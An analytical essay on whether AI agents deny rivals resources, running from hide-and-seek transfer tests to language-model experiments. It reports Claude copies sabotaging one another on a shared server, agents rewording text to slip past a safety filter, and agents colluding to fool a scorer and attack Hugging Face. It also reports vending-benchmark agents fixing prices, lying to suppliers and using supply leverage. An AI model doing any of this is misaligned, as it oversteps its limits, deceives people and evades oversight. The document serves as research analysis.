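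| Object counting | Watch six boxes disappear behind walls and say how many went each way | Slightly worse than curiosity training |
| Lock and return | Find a box, lock it and go back to the start | Slightly better than both alternatives |
| Sequential lock | Lock four boxes in an order it has to discover, using ramps to get between rooms | Slightly better than both |
| Construction from blueprint | Put boxes on one to four marked sites | Slightly better than both |
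| Shelter construction | Build a shelter around a cylinder | Same final score as random parameters, but slower to learn |

The hide-and-seek agents had built shelters around themselves in millions of games, but they learned to build one around a cylinder slightly more slowly than agents that had never seen a box.

Baker and colleagues blame the limited transfer on skill representations that are "entangled and difficult to fine-tune". Roughly, the network stores the ability to place a box with much else it learned in hide-and-seek, so further training can't easily adapt one without disturbing the rest. They suspect the gains on three tasks came from reusing features, such as ways of encoding objects, and that the other two tasks would have required reusing whole skills. OpenAI wrote that the agents plainly had the skill to build shelters in the game but couldn't use it in other contexts after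 a little further training.

The researchers also ran the tasks with policies from each of the six stages. Scores on the lock-and-return task rose with every stage, and policies from the last stage did 20 percent better than policies from the first. The researchers attribute this to better memory. The stage made little difference on the two building tasks, where policies that had learned only to run and chase did about as well as policies that could build forts and lock ramps. On the counting task, the running-and-chasing policies did far better than any later ones, so the agents had lost an ability as training continued.

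This is fairly good evidence that the agents learned habits tied to the game, but the tests have two weaknesses. The researchers reset the last layer of the policy network to random values before each test, so even an agent with a general building skill would have had to relearn how to turn it into actions. The tasks also have no opponents, and two of them reward locking directly. They measure whether an agent can lock and build in a new setting, but provide little evidence about whether it would take something away from a rival that needed it.

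The agents coped better with small changes to hide-and-seek itself. Baker and colleagues tested them, without further training, in games with four to six hiders instead of at most three, three or four ramps instead of two, or more boxes than in training. The hiders' reward fell only gradually with extra hiders or ramps, and hardly at all with extra boxes, so they had evidently not memorised a routine for exactly two ramps. The network's design probably helped, because it processes every ramp with the same parameters, and what it learned about two ramps extends easily to a third. The researchers measured reward, not locking, so the hiders may not have locked all the extra ramps.

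Outside researchers questioned from the start whether the results would generalize. Wojciech Jaśkowski told Quanta Magazine that he was "rather skeptical about its usefulness" and asked whether the result was surprising after Dota and StarCraft. Igor Mordatch, who had worked on the project at OpenAI, said the work was different because the agents had room to grow and taught themselves to make their own tools. The claim about tools seems generous, since the ramps and boxes were there from the first game and the agents only rearranged them.

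Marc Toussaint, a computer scientist at the University of Stuttgart, asked whether such work was meant to copy evolution's ability to fit an agent to one niche, or the ability of humans and higher animals to solve new problems. Bowen Baker did not claim the second ability for the agents, telling Quanta Magazine that they were "so far from anything we would consider intelligent or sentient". Mordatch also granted that the agents' behaviour seemed humanlike but that their knowledge might not be organised as ours is. The results on the five tasks suggest that hide-and-seek produced agents fitted to one niche.

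### Ramps that no seeker can use

Giving the hiders harmless ramps would test more directly what they learned. If they lock ramps because of what seekers can do with them, they should leave the harmless ones alone.

Such a test is hard to design. The experimenter has to freeze the policy, because further training would make pointless locking rarer whatever the hiders had learned before. The hiders also need some way to tell that the ramps are harmless. If the experimenter brought in seekers from an earlier stage that never learned to climb, the hiders couldn't tell them from other seekers, because all seekers stand still while the hiders are locking things. Removing the seekers wouldn't help much either, because the agents receive no information about opponents that are out of sight, so an arena without seekers looks much like one where they are behind a wall.

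One test could start the hiders in a room with no doors, with all the boxes and ramps inside. The agents have range sensors that detect walls, so they could detect that the room is closed. Locking would also need a downside for the hiders, such as less time to eat. If they had nothing to lose by locking the ramps, doing so would reveal little about whether they seek control.

A hider that kept locking harmless ramps might be following a fixed habit, or it might have learned to control objects for the sake of control. An experimenter could test which by adding an unfamiliar tool that seekers can use and seeing whether the hiders take it away.

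| What the hiders learned | Do they lock harmless ramps? | Do they remove an unfamiliar tool that helps seekers? |
|---|---|---|
| Lock every ramp | Yes | No |
| Lock ramps that seekers could use | No | No |
| Remove anything that seekers could use | No | Yes |
| Control objects for its own sake | Yes | Yes |

Only the last two rows describe a general tendency to control resources. Carlsmith would need the third row for his extrapolation to money and computing power, because it is the one in which agents control whatever resources are useful in a new situation.

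OpenAI's agents are poorly suited to the unfamiliar-tool test. Their network has a separate input function for each type of object, and Baker and colleagues had to add a new layer before agents could perceive the marked sites in the blueprint task. The hiders couldn't perceive a ladder unless the experimenter presented it to the network as a box or a ramp. The harmless-ramp test is more practical. OpenAI released a trained policy for the corner-room arena along with the game's code, so someone could try a rough version by checking whether hiders still drag in a ramp that poses no threat.

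Pretrained agents would be easier to study. If a hider in *AgentGarten* learned to keep ramps from seekers, an experimenter could read its note to see whether it covered only ramps or anything a seeker could climb. They could then give the same note to a new hider in an arena with different tools.

### Shields without monsters, keys without doors

*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes the closest comparable test on other agents, a grid game in which an agent earns +1 for each apple it collects and −1 when a monster catches it. The agent can also pick up shields, which earn nothing, but when a monster runs into a shielded agent, both the monster and the shield disappear. Once no monsters are left, the best policy is to ignore shields and collect apples.

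Shah and colleagues trained one agent on 25-step episodes, during which monsters were almost always around, and tested it on 200-step episodes. In the longer episodes it often destroyed every monster but kept collecting shields, so it gathered fewer apples. It did adjust somewhat, so its behaviour lay between a fixed habit and a sensible response. Agents trained on 100-step episodes had met situations without monsters, and once the monsters were gone, they picked up shields no more often than an agent moving at random.

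A shield, like a locked ramp, is useful only against an opponent. OpenAI's hiders were in much the same position as the agent with short episodes. By the time they were locking ramps, they nearly always faced seekers that could climb, because self-play matched them with opponents at the same stage of training. They would therefore probably keep locking ramps even when they were harmless, at least some of the time.

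The random layouts of hide-and-seek might not have prevented this. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes agents trained on many varied game levels in which the reward, a coin, was always at the far right. When the coin was somewhere else, they generally ran past it to the right-hand end. The variety in the levels hadn't helped because the coin's position never varied. Putting the coin in a random place in 2 percent of training levels greatly reduced the problem. A small share of games with visibly harmless ramps might likewise teach hiders to lock only the dangerous ones.

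The same paper includes a test of instrumental behaviour in a setting with no opponent. An agent moved through mazes containing keys and chests. Each chest it opened used up a key, and it earned a reward only for opening chests. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so collecting every key was a good policy. In the test there were twice as many keys as chests, and the agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest. It sometimes tried to reach the pictures of keys at the top of the screen, which showed how many it was carrying.

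Experiments like these are informative only if the two possible goals lead to different behaviour. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025), which uses the same kind of maze, calls a level "distinguishing" if an agent that values keys for themselves would take long detours that an agent interested only in chests would avoid. Almost all late hide-and-seek games were non-distinguishing in this sense, because ramps were dangerous and hiders that had learned any of the four lessons in the table above would have locked them.

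Thorstad doubts that such failures say much about more advanced systems. He argues that the examples often depend on very simple agents, and that any current language model can explain why it is a mistake to collect keys and ignore chests. GPT-4o rejected this strategy when he suggested it, though explaining a mistake is easier than avoiding it in play.

*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) tested this question with GPT-OSS-20B, a fairly small language model that had to cross a grid to reach a goal. When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key and got through every time. When the researchers removed the door but left the key, the model still picked it up in 17 percent of runs. Three quarters of its mistaken moves went towards the key. On grids with two equally short routes, one of which passed a useless key,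 it collected the key 67 percent of the time, compared with the roughly 50 percent we would expect if the key didn't affect its choice of route.

Nobody had trained the model on this game. The researchers suggest that it had learned to associate keys with progress in its earlier training, so a language model can bring such a habit to a new game. But the habit was mild, since the model still reached the goal in 98.9 percent of runs with the door gone. This supports Thorstad's view that language models are less prone to the extreme version of this failure.

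## Do language-model agents lock each other out of shared computers?

Copies of Anthropic's Claude models have locked each other out of a shared computer in a test that gave them incompatible jobs, although nobody told them to attack. Copies of older models often ended the conflict this way. Copies of a newer model, Claude Mythos 5, nearly always reached a truce, but sometimes only after one had locked the others out.

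### Three agents and one program

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (August 2026) describes a test with three copies of one Claude model, which didn't know about each other at the start. Each copy had its own virtual machine (a computer simulated in software). All three could also reach a fourth machine, which held the Python backend of an application (the part that users don't see). Each agent's task was to move this backend to a different programming language. The three languages were Go, Rust and TypeScript, according to TechRadar's *Why are ‘paranoid’ Claude agents launching a turf war*. Each episode lasted four hours, and Anthropic ran 120 episodes with each model.

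The jobs were incompatible because the backend could end up in only one language. An agent that installed its Rust version might return to find a Go version in its place, with no explanation. Anthropic reports that all the models quickly assumed the others were obstructing them on purpose. They stopped their rivals' programs, sometimes with scripts that did so repeatedly, and disguised their own. They also disabled rivals' accounts and planted harmful code, some of which copied itself or looked like another agent's work.

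Some agents noted that locking others out might be wrong. One copy of Mythos Preview considered taking away the other two users' access, which it called "very aggressive, potentially harmful to real colleagues". It weighed that option against an endless cycle of overwriting that would leave the system unusable. The word "colleagues" suggests that it didn't know its rivals were copies of itself.

Disabling a rival's account on the fourth machine is resource denial, because the rival can still run on its own machine but can't reach the one it needs for its task. Like a hider's lock, the block stays in place without anyone guarding it. It is a less clear example than ramp locking, though, because the winner keeps using the machine it has closed to the others, whereas a hider in a fort had no use for a ramp.

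### How the contests ended

Anthropic counted a run as settled by force if one agent locked the others out, by passivity if all but one agent refused to continue, and by truce if all three agreed on a resolution. The models differed widely in how their runs were settled.

| Model | How its runs ended |
|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 | About 60 percent by force, the rest unsettled |
| Opus 4.8 | Mostly settled within two hours |
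| Mythos Preview | Mostly settled within two hours, in some runs by force and then by truce |
| Sonnet 5 | Second-highest share of truces |
| Mythos 5 | 98 percent by truce, in some runs after force |

The 60 percent figure is approximate and comes from LobsterBlog, a newsletter. At that rate, each older model would have left 47 or 48 of its 120 runs unsettled, which fits Anthropic's statement that these models left dozens of conflicts unresolved.

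The 98 percent truce rate for Mythos 5, or about 118 runs, describes only how the runs ended. In some runs, one agent won by force, then reversed its actions and joined a truce. Anthropic writes that Mythos-class models "often successfully lock out other agents before resolving conflicts productively". The share of Mythos 5 runs that included a lockout must therefore be higher, possibly much higher, than the 2 percent that didn't end in a truce. Anthropic concludes that more capable models don't necessarily coordinate better and can take forceful action sooner.

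To reach a truce, agents typically left messages in the project's files. They apologised, removed their harmful code, explained that they had conflicting instructions and asked for a human to step in. One copy of Opus 4.8 wrote that its peers had acted with integrity and admitted, "I behaved badly with the cloaked daemon", referring to a background program it had hidden.

In several episodes, copies of Mythos 5 instead settled the matter peacefully, through a tournament that no user had agreed to. They agreed to compare how well the application performed in each language and keep the winner. The Rust agent reasoned that Rust would probably win, and called its own proposal "self-serving but genuinely principled". It also reminded itself not to appear to be choosing the measure in its own favor. The Go and TypeScript agents lost, handed over the code and abandoned their users' requests.

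An agent might prefer a contest of this kind to a fight because it can expect a higher score. Suppose it scores 1 if its language is in place at the end and 0 otherwise, and that an unsettled run counts as 0 for everyone. If three equally matched copies fight and 60 percent of fights produce a winner, each averages 0.6 / 3 = 0.2. Drawing lots would give each an average of 0.33. An agent that expects to win a speed test half the time would expect to average 0.5.

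By the same measure, standing down scores 0, so an agent that cared only about its task would never agree to it. A Go agent with that motive would refuse to hold a speed test it expected to lose. Any such agent would also break an agreement once its rivals had stopped defending themselves, because locking them out then would score 1. The copies of Mythos 5 mostly did not behave this way. Their truces suggest that something besides completing the task affected what they did.

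### The comparison with hide-and-seek

The two contests are similar in many ways, but they differ in what the agents had learned beforehand and in whether a bargain was possible.

| | Hide-and-seek | The shared backend |
|---|---|---|
| Goals | One team's gain is the other's loss | At most one agent can succeed, but all three can fail |
| What agents can lock | Boxes and ramps | Access to the fourth machine |
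| Head start | 96 steps for the hiders | None |
| Instruction or reward for attacking | None | None |
| Practice in the contest before the first lockout | About 110 million episodes | None |
| Agreements between opponents | None | Nearly all runs with Mythos 5 |

Anthropic's agents locked each other out without the head start that OpenAI's hiders always had. They also had a reason to bargain, because they could all lose, for example if constant sabotage left the backend unusable. Opponents in a zero-sum game such as hide-and-seek lack that reason, since any gain for one side is a loss for the other.

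The most important difference from self-play is that the Claude agents had no practice. OpenAI's hiders began with random parameters, and the reward for hiding shaped everything they did with a ramp. The Claude agents began with a language model's knowledge of computers and conflict, and their parameters stayed fixed for the four hours, so whatever led them to lock each other out was already present when the contest began. The test therefore shows how these models behave in a conflict, but not what they would learn if they were rewarded for winning one.

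Seemant Sehgal, who runs the security company BreachLock, told TechRadar that conflict is "a foreseeable outcome" when AI agents have clashing goals and the power to pursue them. This resembles the objection that OpenAI's designers had supplied the lock. It is a fair point about the conflict itself, since Anthropic set the agents against each other and left them able to revoke each other's access. But every model received the same tasks on the same kind of machines, so differences between the models must explain why the results ranged from mostly force to almost entirely truces.

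### What could have caused the lockouts

Two months before the experiment, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 described a similar clash that nobody had planned. Several copies of Mythos 5 were solving maths problems when a faulty set-up put some of them in the same working directory, where they shared files, tools and a limit on how often they could call a service. Many of them killed the agents they shared with, and used disguises and decoys to try to avoid being killed themselves. Anthropic wrote that something seen in real-world deployment had inspired the August test, and this may be the behaviour it meant.

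Killing another agent incapacitates it, which goes further than closing an account. Strikingly, the agents' goals were compatible, since one agent could solve its problem without stopping another from solving a different one. They competed only for the means of working. They also misunderstood what was happening. Some concluded that a safety filter was reacting to certain words in their reasoning, and changed their vocabulary to get past it.

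Anthropic calls such clashes very rare. It monitored most of its internal traffic and found only this one. The August figures show what Claude models do once they are in a conflict, but they don't measure how often conflicts happen.

Reinforcement learning on ordinary tasks is one possible reason models behave this way without practice. Anthropic trains Claude partly by this method, and rewarding finished tasks may favour persistence in removing obstacles. Anthropic observes that newer models can work for longer partly because they deal with more obstacles on their own, and a model could treat a rival's program as another obstacle. If this is the cause, rewarding outcomes on ordinary tasks has taught models something about control that carries over to new situations. Tests of OpenAI's hiders did not find this kind of transfer.

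The models' training data also includes a great deal of text about how administrators protect computers from intruders. An agent that concludes its server is under attack may be imitating those administrators, or it may infer from its situation that its version will survive only if nobody else can replace it.

An experimenter could begin to separate these explanations by telling the agents from the start that their colleagues have conflicting instructions. An agent imitating a defender would then have no intruder to repel, but an agent that had learned to clear away obstacles would still have two colleagues in its way. Comparing the same model before and after reinforcement learning, as Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues did for exploits, would also help.

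A third test would put a harmless neighbour on the machine, much like giving hiders ramps that no seeker can use. In a loosely similar experiment, Anthropic had 10 to 80 agents spend 12 hours building a fantasy game in a shared code repository, and it reports no sabotage. Copies of Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 made many conflicting changes and then abandoned them, while copies of Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview mostly avoided conflict by keeping to their own files. Sharing a workspace is evidently not enough to make agents sabotage each other, at least when they have a common goal and plenty of room.

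The cause of the truces is also unclear. Anthropic suspects that the better models consider how others see the situation, and that Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 kept escalating because they didn't. Mythos 5 may also have guessed that it was being tested, since Anthropic found it somewhat more likely to consider this possibility than many earlier Claude models. When researchers suppressed this awareness inside the model, its behaviour in their main safety tests didn't change dramatically, which counts against the idea that Mythos 5 makes peace only because it thinks it is being tested. But none of those tests was a turf war, and the system card doesn't mention a truce in the accidental turf war.

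### Crowding out a shared queue

Agents can also keep each other from using a resource without touching each other's accounts or programs. In another of Anthropic's experiments, agents managed queues of jobs for a system that could handle only limited traffic. With no other way to coordinate, they wrote background programs that requested a place up to 30 times a second. In one run, the system received 2.4 million requests and accepted 117 jobs.

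A single program sending 30 requests a second makes 108,000 an hour, so it would take about 22 hours to make 2.4 million. A modest number of agents running such programs can flood the system. Anthropic doesn't say how many jobs the system would have accepted from an orderly queue, so we can't tell how much work the flood prevented.

Each agent's flood of requests made the system nearly unavailable to the others, which is resource denial if we judge by effect. But each agent sent requests to get its own job through, and it would have gained just as much if its rivals had somehow been served too. Judged by how the agents gained, the flooding was use, and the others' loss was a side effect. It would become denial if, after its own jobs were done, an agent kept sending requests to make a competitor wait.

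The closest comparison among the earlier games is the shared stock of apples that Perolat and colleagues studied. The stock recovered once agents limited the number of pickers by tagging one another. The agents at the job queue could also have benefited from a limit, but no single agent could gain by slowing down while the others kept making requests.

Such floods are more likely when the agents are copies of one model, because copies tend to make the same choice in the same situation. In one of Anthropic's runs, 18 of 30 agents independently gave a code branch the same name. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, copies that could talk to each other still settled on one strategy and all defected at once, which lowered every agent's reward.

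### Agents that gave up their own tasks

Some OpenAI agents cooperated during a test of cybersecurity skills in July 2026, which is evidence against a general tendency to shut other agents out. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) examined the incident. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents apart, but about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages. They worked together to fool the scoring system, and about 700 took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, which evaluates AI systems, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, which studies AI safety.

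Some agents ran experiments for the group that were likely to ruin their own tasks. A few volunteered to disable a program their own task depended on, with no way to restore it if the experiment failed. This is close to the opposite of resource denial, since these agents gave up something they needed so that others could benefit.

The sacrifices were often small, because many of the agents had been given impossible tasks by mistake and had little hope of succeeding honestly. Other agents sought out and recruited those that had almost used up their budgets, sometimes putting heavy pressure on them. In one message, a recruiter assured an agent that it had no score left to lose. According to i24NEWS's *AI agents are learning to work together* (2026), another agent at first questioned whether giving up its remaining time was worth it, but agreed after repeated encouragement. These cases are better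 evidence that agents will help a group when they have little to lose than that they will give up a likely success.

The agents also had little to gain by removing one another, because they shared a goal and a reliable way to fool the scorer would have helped them all. They adopted conventions for marking who was in charge of a piece of shared infrastructure and for asking others to wait or stop. Wijk and colleagues add that coordination still sometimes broke down into conflict.

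OpenAI's agents and Anthropic's were different models, so we can't conclude from the contrast alone that goals made the difference. A comparison within one model is more useful. Anthropic gave 45 copies of Mythos Preview a forum and the common task of finding security flaws in 15 software projects. The copies built tools, specialised and reviewed each other's findings. Copies of the same model fought each other when their instructions were incompatible. This fits the pattern in the apple-gathering games, where agents left each other alone as long as they gained nothing by removing a rival. The clash over maths problems fits less well, unless the shared files and limits had made the agents' work impossible.

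Or Rubin, a sociologist at Tel Aviv University, suggested three possible explanations for the sacrifices to i24NEWS. Models may give in to pressure because their training makes them agreeable, they may follow examples of solidarity in human writing, or some may have trained in groups that earned a shared reward. Human writing is a weak explanation on its own because it contains at least as many feuds as sacrifices, so it could account for either result.

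Agents that cooperate with each other may still behave badly towards people. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* notes that there is so far no evidence that any agent tried to report the group or stop it.

### Other companies' models

Anthropic's turf-war results cover only Claude models, and each model faced only copies of itself. In *Welfare Regard in Multi-Agent Systems*, Cassel, Azarbal and Soligo (2026) studied the related question of whether models from five companies act with consideration for other models. They tested Kimi K3, Grok 4.3, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.8 in seven settings. Opus 4.8 generally showed the most consideration, followed by Kimi K3. For example, Opus 4.8 was the most likely to support an agent that expressed distress while working under it.

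Opus 4.8 nevertheless sabotaged its own copies in the turf war. One reason may be that an agent that lets a rival's version of the backend stand gives up its whole task. Cassel and colleagues found that Opus 4.8 showed more consideration when helping interfered less with its other aims. They caution that they measured only apparent consideration, since a model can act helpfully for other reasons.

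Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro treated models from their own family better than others. If that preference carries over to conflicts, and the agents can tell who their rivals are, models from different companies could agree to fewer truces than copies of the same model. If one copy is ready to stop fighting, the others probably are too. By contrast, a copy of Mythos 5 that shared a server with two copies of Opus 4.6 might offer a truce and be locked out.

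## Do language-model agents use control of supplies against business rivals?

Some Claude models have used control of supplies against rivals in a simulated market. They sent competitors to expensive suppliers, and one offered its rivals cheap stock if they followed its prices. The evidence comes from Andon Labs, which tests AI agents by having them run small businesses. Andon Labs has counted how often models fix prices, but its evidence on supply control is mostly individual examples.

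### Competing vending machines

*Vending-Bench* (Petersson, 2025), the first version of the test, had no competitors. It put a language model in charge of one simulated vending machine to test whether it could run a simple business over a long period. It also measured whether a model could acquire capital, which Petersson calls "a necessity in many hypothetical dangerous AI scenarios". Two of the models made a profit in most runs, but every model failed in some runs, for example because it forgot orders or misread a delivery schedule.

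Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2* describes the current version, in which an agent starts with $500 and runs a vending machine for one simulated year. It pays $2 a day for the machine's spot, and the run ends early if it fails to pay for more than ten days in a row. The agent searches the internet for suppliers, bargains with them by email, stocks the machine and sets prices. Some suppliers try to cheat it, and reliable ones can go out of business. The score is the agent's final bank balance.

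Vending-Bench Arena puts several agents at the same location, each with its own vending machine. They can email each other, trade and cooperate, but Andon Labs scores each one separately. Customers almost always buy the cheapest option, according to Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026), so the agents often end up in price wars.

In its published prompt, Andon Labs tells the agent that it will be "judged solely on your bank account balance". Claude World's *Opus 4.6 on Vending-Bench* (2026) quotes a blunter line, "Do whatever it takes to maximize your bank account balance", and presents it as the whole prompt. The published prompt is much longer and also covers practical matters such as deliveries and fees.

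The Arena isn't zero-sum, because a fall in a rival's balance doesn't by itself raise an agent's own. As in the apple-gathering games, hurting a rival helps an agent only if it leaves the agent more to collect, which here means more customers or a higher price.

### Opus 4.6 and its three competitors

In games that Andon Labs reported in February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 competed with Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.2 and the older Claude Opus 4.5. According to the business magazine Inc., Opus 4.6 misled its rivals into using more expensive suppliers and kept its own cheap ones secret. The technology site Futurism adds that Opus 4.6 denied this several simulated months later. Opus 4.6 also sold Kit Kats and Snickers at a large markup to competitors that badly needed stock.

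Opus 4.6 fixed prices too. It told one competitor that it and the GPT-5.2 agent were charging $2.50 for standard items and $3.00 for water, and asked the competitor to charge similar prices. TechRadar's *Claude surprised researchers by running a vending machine business* reports that when the GPT-5.2 machine ran out of Kit Kats, Opus 4.6 raised its own price for them by 75 percent.

Only some of this behaviour involves controlling a resource. The table sorts the main kinds of behaviour that Andon Labs has seen in Opus 4.6 and later models by how they affect a rival's supplies.

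| Behaviour | Effect on the rival | Control of supplies? |
|---|---|---|
| Sending a rival to expensive suppliers and hiding cheap ones | It pays more for its stock | Yes |
| Supplying a rival on condition that it follows the agent's prices | It risks its stock, or its discount, if it sets its own prices | Yes |
| Selling to a rival at a markup | It gets stock it lacked, at a high price | Only if it comes to depend on the seller |
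| Raising prices when a rival runs out | None on its stock | No |
| Agreeing on prices with a rival | It usually earns more | No |
| Breaking such an agreement | It loses customers | No |
| Inventing quotes to bargain with a supplier | None on its stock | No |

Sending a rival to an expensive supplier is a weak form of resource denial, because the rival can still find the cheap supplier with a better search. A seeker, by contrast, cannot release a locked ramp.

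Selling stock to a rival on conditions differs from resource denial because it gives the rival something it needs. The seller's control comes from being able to stop selling. Hide-and-seek has no equivalent, since a hider can't lend a seeker a ramp in return for a promise.

### What a hold over supplies is worth

An example with invented figures shows why controlling supplies might benefit an agent whose only goal is to increase its own balance. Suppose two vending machines stand side by side. Customers buy 30 cans a day at any price up to $2.50, always from the cheaper machine, and split evenly if the prices are equal. The best supplier charges 80 cents a can.

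| Arrangement | Agent's profit per day | Rival's profit per day |
|---|---|---|
| Price war, both pay 80 cents a can | About 0 | About 0 |
| Price war, rival pays $1.30 a can | $14.70 | 0 |
| Both keep to an agreed price of $2.50 | $25.50 | $25.50 |
| Agent secretly charges $2.49 | $50.70 | 0 |
| Rival buys from the agent at $1.30, both charge $2.50 | $33.00 | $18.00 |

If both machines pay 80 cents a can, each undercuts the other until the price is close to 80 cents and they earn almost nothing. If the agent has steered its rival to a supplier that charges $1.30, the price war stops earlier, because the rival loses money on every can it sells for less than that. The agent can then charge $1.29, sell all 30 cans and earn 49 cents on each.

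Fixing prices is more profitable than a price war, but the agreement is fragile because either side can almost double its profit for a day by charging a cent less than the agreed price. If both do so, the price war resumes.

A wholesaler can enforce the agreement. Suppose the rival buys its cans from the agent at $1.30. It can still undercut the agent and earn $35.70 that day instead of $18, but the agent can then refuse to sell to it. This threat works only if the rival can't buy cans elsewhere. If the rival knows a supplier that charges 80 cents, it loses nothing when the agent cuts it off, so an agent that sells wholesale gains more from hiding its own suppliers.

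An agent trying to fix prices may also seek control of a rival's stock in case the rival breaks their agreement. Price-fixing and supply control can therefore go together, even though only supply control is control of a resource.

### From Mythos Preview to Fable 5

Andon Labs lists "using supply leverage to dictate a competitor's prices" among the practices of Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview. The list, which also includes price cartels and lies about refunds, covers the three models as a group, so it doesn't show how often each model used each practice. When playing alone, Opus 4.7 was the most successful Claude model up to that point, with an average balance of $10,937.

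Andon Labs found no case in which Opus 4.8, released in May 2026, used supplies as leverage or showed the other deceptive and power-seeking behaviour of its predecessors. It still fixed prices, though less often than the earlier models. In one game, it accepted another agent's proposal and raised its main drink prices by about 34 percent. It also threatened a competitor with a price war, warning that it and a third agent had "far deeper reserves". That threat relied on the agent's own money and did not involve the competitor's stock.

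The behaviour returned less than two weeks later. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) describes five Arena games in which Claude Fable 5 faced Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. Fable 5 once planned to turn a competitor into a wholesale customer and then dictate its prices, writing of "locking him into a dependent relationship where I control the supply chain".

That sentence makes the purpose clearer than anything in the hide-and-seek experiment, where researchers had to infer from millions of games why hiders locked ramps. Like the Claude agents that locked each other out on a shared computer, Fable 5 hadn't practised beforehand. But this is only one plan, and planning to make a competitor dependent is weaker evidence than having done so.

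Fable 5 also started every price cartel in the five games. Opus 4.8 accepted some of its invitations, and GPT-5.5 accepted none. Fable 5 still finished behind both of them.

Because five games is a small sample, Andon Labs ran 24 more in other business simulations. Fable 5 formed cartels in 9 of its 12 runs and Opus 4.8 in 4 of 12. If the two models were equally inclined to form cartels, a gap at least this large would occur by chance about one time in ten. Fable 5 may have formed more cartels partly because it sent about six times as many emails to other agents. Andon Labs found that email volume doesn't explain the whole difference, because the share of messages about coordination was also more than twice as high for Fable 5 as for Opus 4.8.

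Andon Labs' count shows that Fable 5 was probably more willing to collude than Opus 4.8. The count covers only cartels, so it doesn't show whether Fable 5 was also more willing to control supplies.

### Opus 5 and the competitors that followed

The clearest case of an agent offering supplies with conditions came from Claude Opus 5, which competed with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 in games that Andon Labs published at the end of July. According to the Japanese technology site TechFeed, which summarises a TechCrunch report, Opus 5 set up a wholesale business unprompted, then offered its competitors bulk discounts if they followed its retail prices.

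A conditional discount is milder than a threat to cut off supplies, because a competitor that refuses it can still buy elsewhere. The discount becomes more coercive as the competitor's other options get worse. In the example above, a competitor whose only other known supplier charges $1.30 a can would give up a good deal by refusing cans at $1.00, while one that can get them for $0.80 could ignore the offer.

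All three models made price agreements and broke them. Opus 5 broke 11, GPT-5.6 Sol two and Kimi K3 one. *AI Model Cheats Its Way to Top Score in Vending Machine Simulation* (2026) describes how GPT-5.6 Sol persuaded the others to accept a minimum price and then undercut it. Opus 5 dropped a deal with Kimi K3 and said nothing about it for a week. Kimi K3 kept its prices up and lost customers as both competitors undercut it, but Opus 5 did not interfere with Kimi K3's stock.

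TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* reports that, at one point in the simulation, Opus 5 identified that fixing prices could violate the Sherman Act, a US antitrust law. The model later proposed price floors anyway, as well as dividing products among the competitors.

Opus 5's average balance when playing alone was $11,182, so that figure doesn't measure how much it earned from its treatment of rivals. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) mistakenly gives it as the average for the competitive games.

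The next models colluded less. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) describes four Arena games from September. Opus 5.5 considered collusion about thirty times and rejected it every time, whereas Opus 5 had proposed or joined cartels in all six of its Arena games. GPT-6 Sol won three of the four September games and averaged $10,530, against $8,094 for Opus 5.5 and $7,930 for Grok 4.7.

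Andon Labs' summary of how the three models misbehaved doesn't mention using supplies to control a rival. All three models lied to suppliers, however. Opus 5.5 once multiplied the prices it had paid by about 0.79 and told a new supplier that a previous distributor had charged the reduced prices. Andon Labs counts a false price as a lie only if the model had the true figure in front of it or its reasoning shows that it invented the number on purpose.

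A model can therefore stop colluding but keep deceiving suppliers. If these behaviors all came from one drive for control, we would expect them to rise and fall together more closely than they did between Opus 5 and Opus 5.5.

### The training that Anthropic removed

Changes in training may explain some of the differences between models. In its system card for Opus 4.8, a published report on the model's testing, Anthropic attributes Opus 4.8's better behavior than Opus 4.7 in the vending-machine test to a change in training. Opus 4.7 had training that "focused on business skills and robustness against adversarial agents". Anthropic found that this training had "inadvertently contributed to misaligned behavior including dishonesty" and removed it for Opus 4.8.

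According to Anthropic, Opus 4.8 didn't show the same misaligned behaviour but was easier to scam and worse at negotiating with other agents. Andon Labs found that it sent about thirty times as much money to fraudulent wholesalers as Opus 4.7. In one run, it spent over $9,000 on a worthless upgrade that a supplier sold as a "membership". It also accepted supplier prices about twice as high as those Opus 4.7 negotiated.

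We would expect roughly these losses from removing lessons in business and in dealing with adversaries, which makes Anthropic's explanation more plausible. But Opus 4.8 also left its machine mostly empty, refused to lower prices when sales stopped, and rewrote the same strategy document about a hundred times in a run. Those problems suggest something more general had gone wrong.

The balances depend heavily on how much each model reasoned before acting, which users can control with an effort setting.

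| Effort setting | Opus 4.7 | Opus 4.8 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | $7,971 | $5,787 | $2,184 |
| Max | $10,937 | $2,992 | $7,945 |

Removing the training probably doesn't explain the whole gap, because nearly three quarters of it disappears at the lower setting. Andon Labs suggests that Opus 4.8 filled its working memory too quickly at the Max setting. It produced about five times as much reasoning as Opus 4.7, so the software condensed its memory more than twice as often, and the model may have lost important details each time.

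The two models are also different releases, and Anthropic may have changed many other things between them. To isolate the effect of the removed training, Anthropic would need to take one partly trained model, finish training one copy with the component and another without it, and run both against the same competitors in many games. The published Arena games didn't even use the same competitors. Opus 4.8 faced GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7, while Opus 5 faced GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3, and a model's chances of forming a cartel depend partly on which models it invites.

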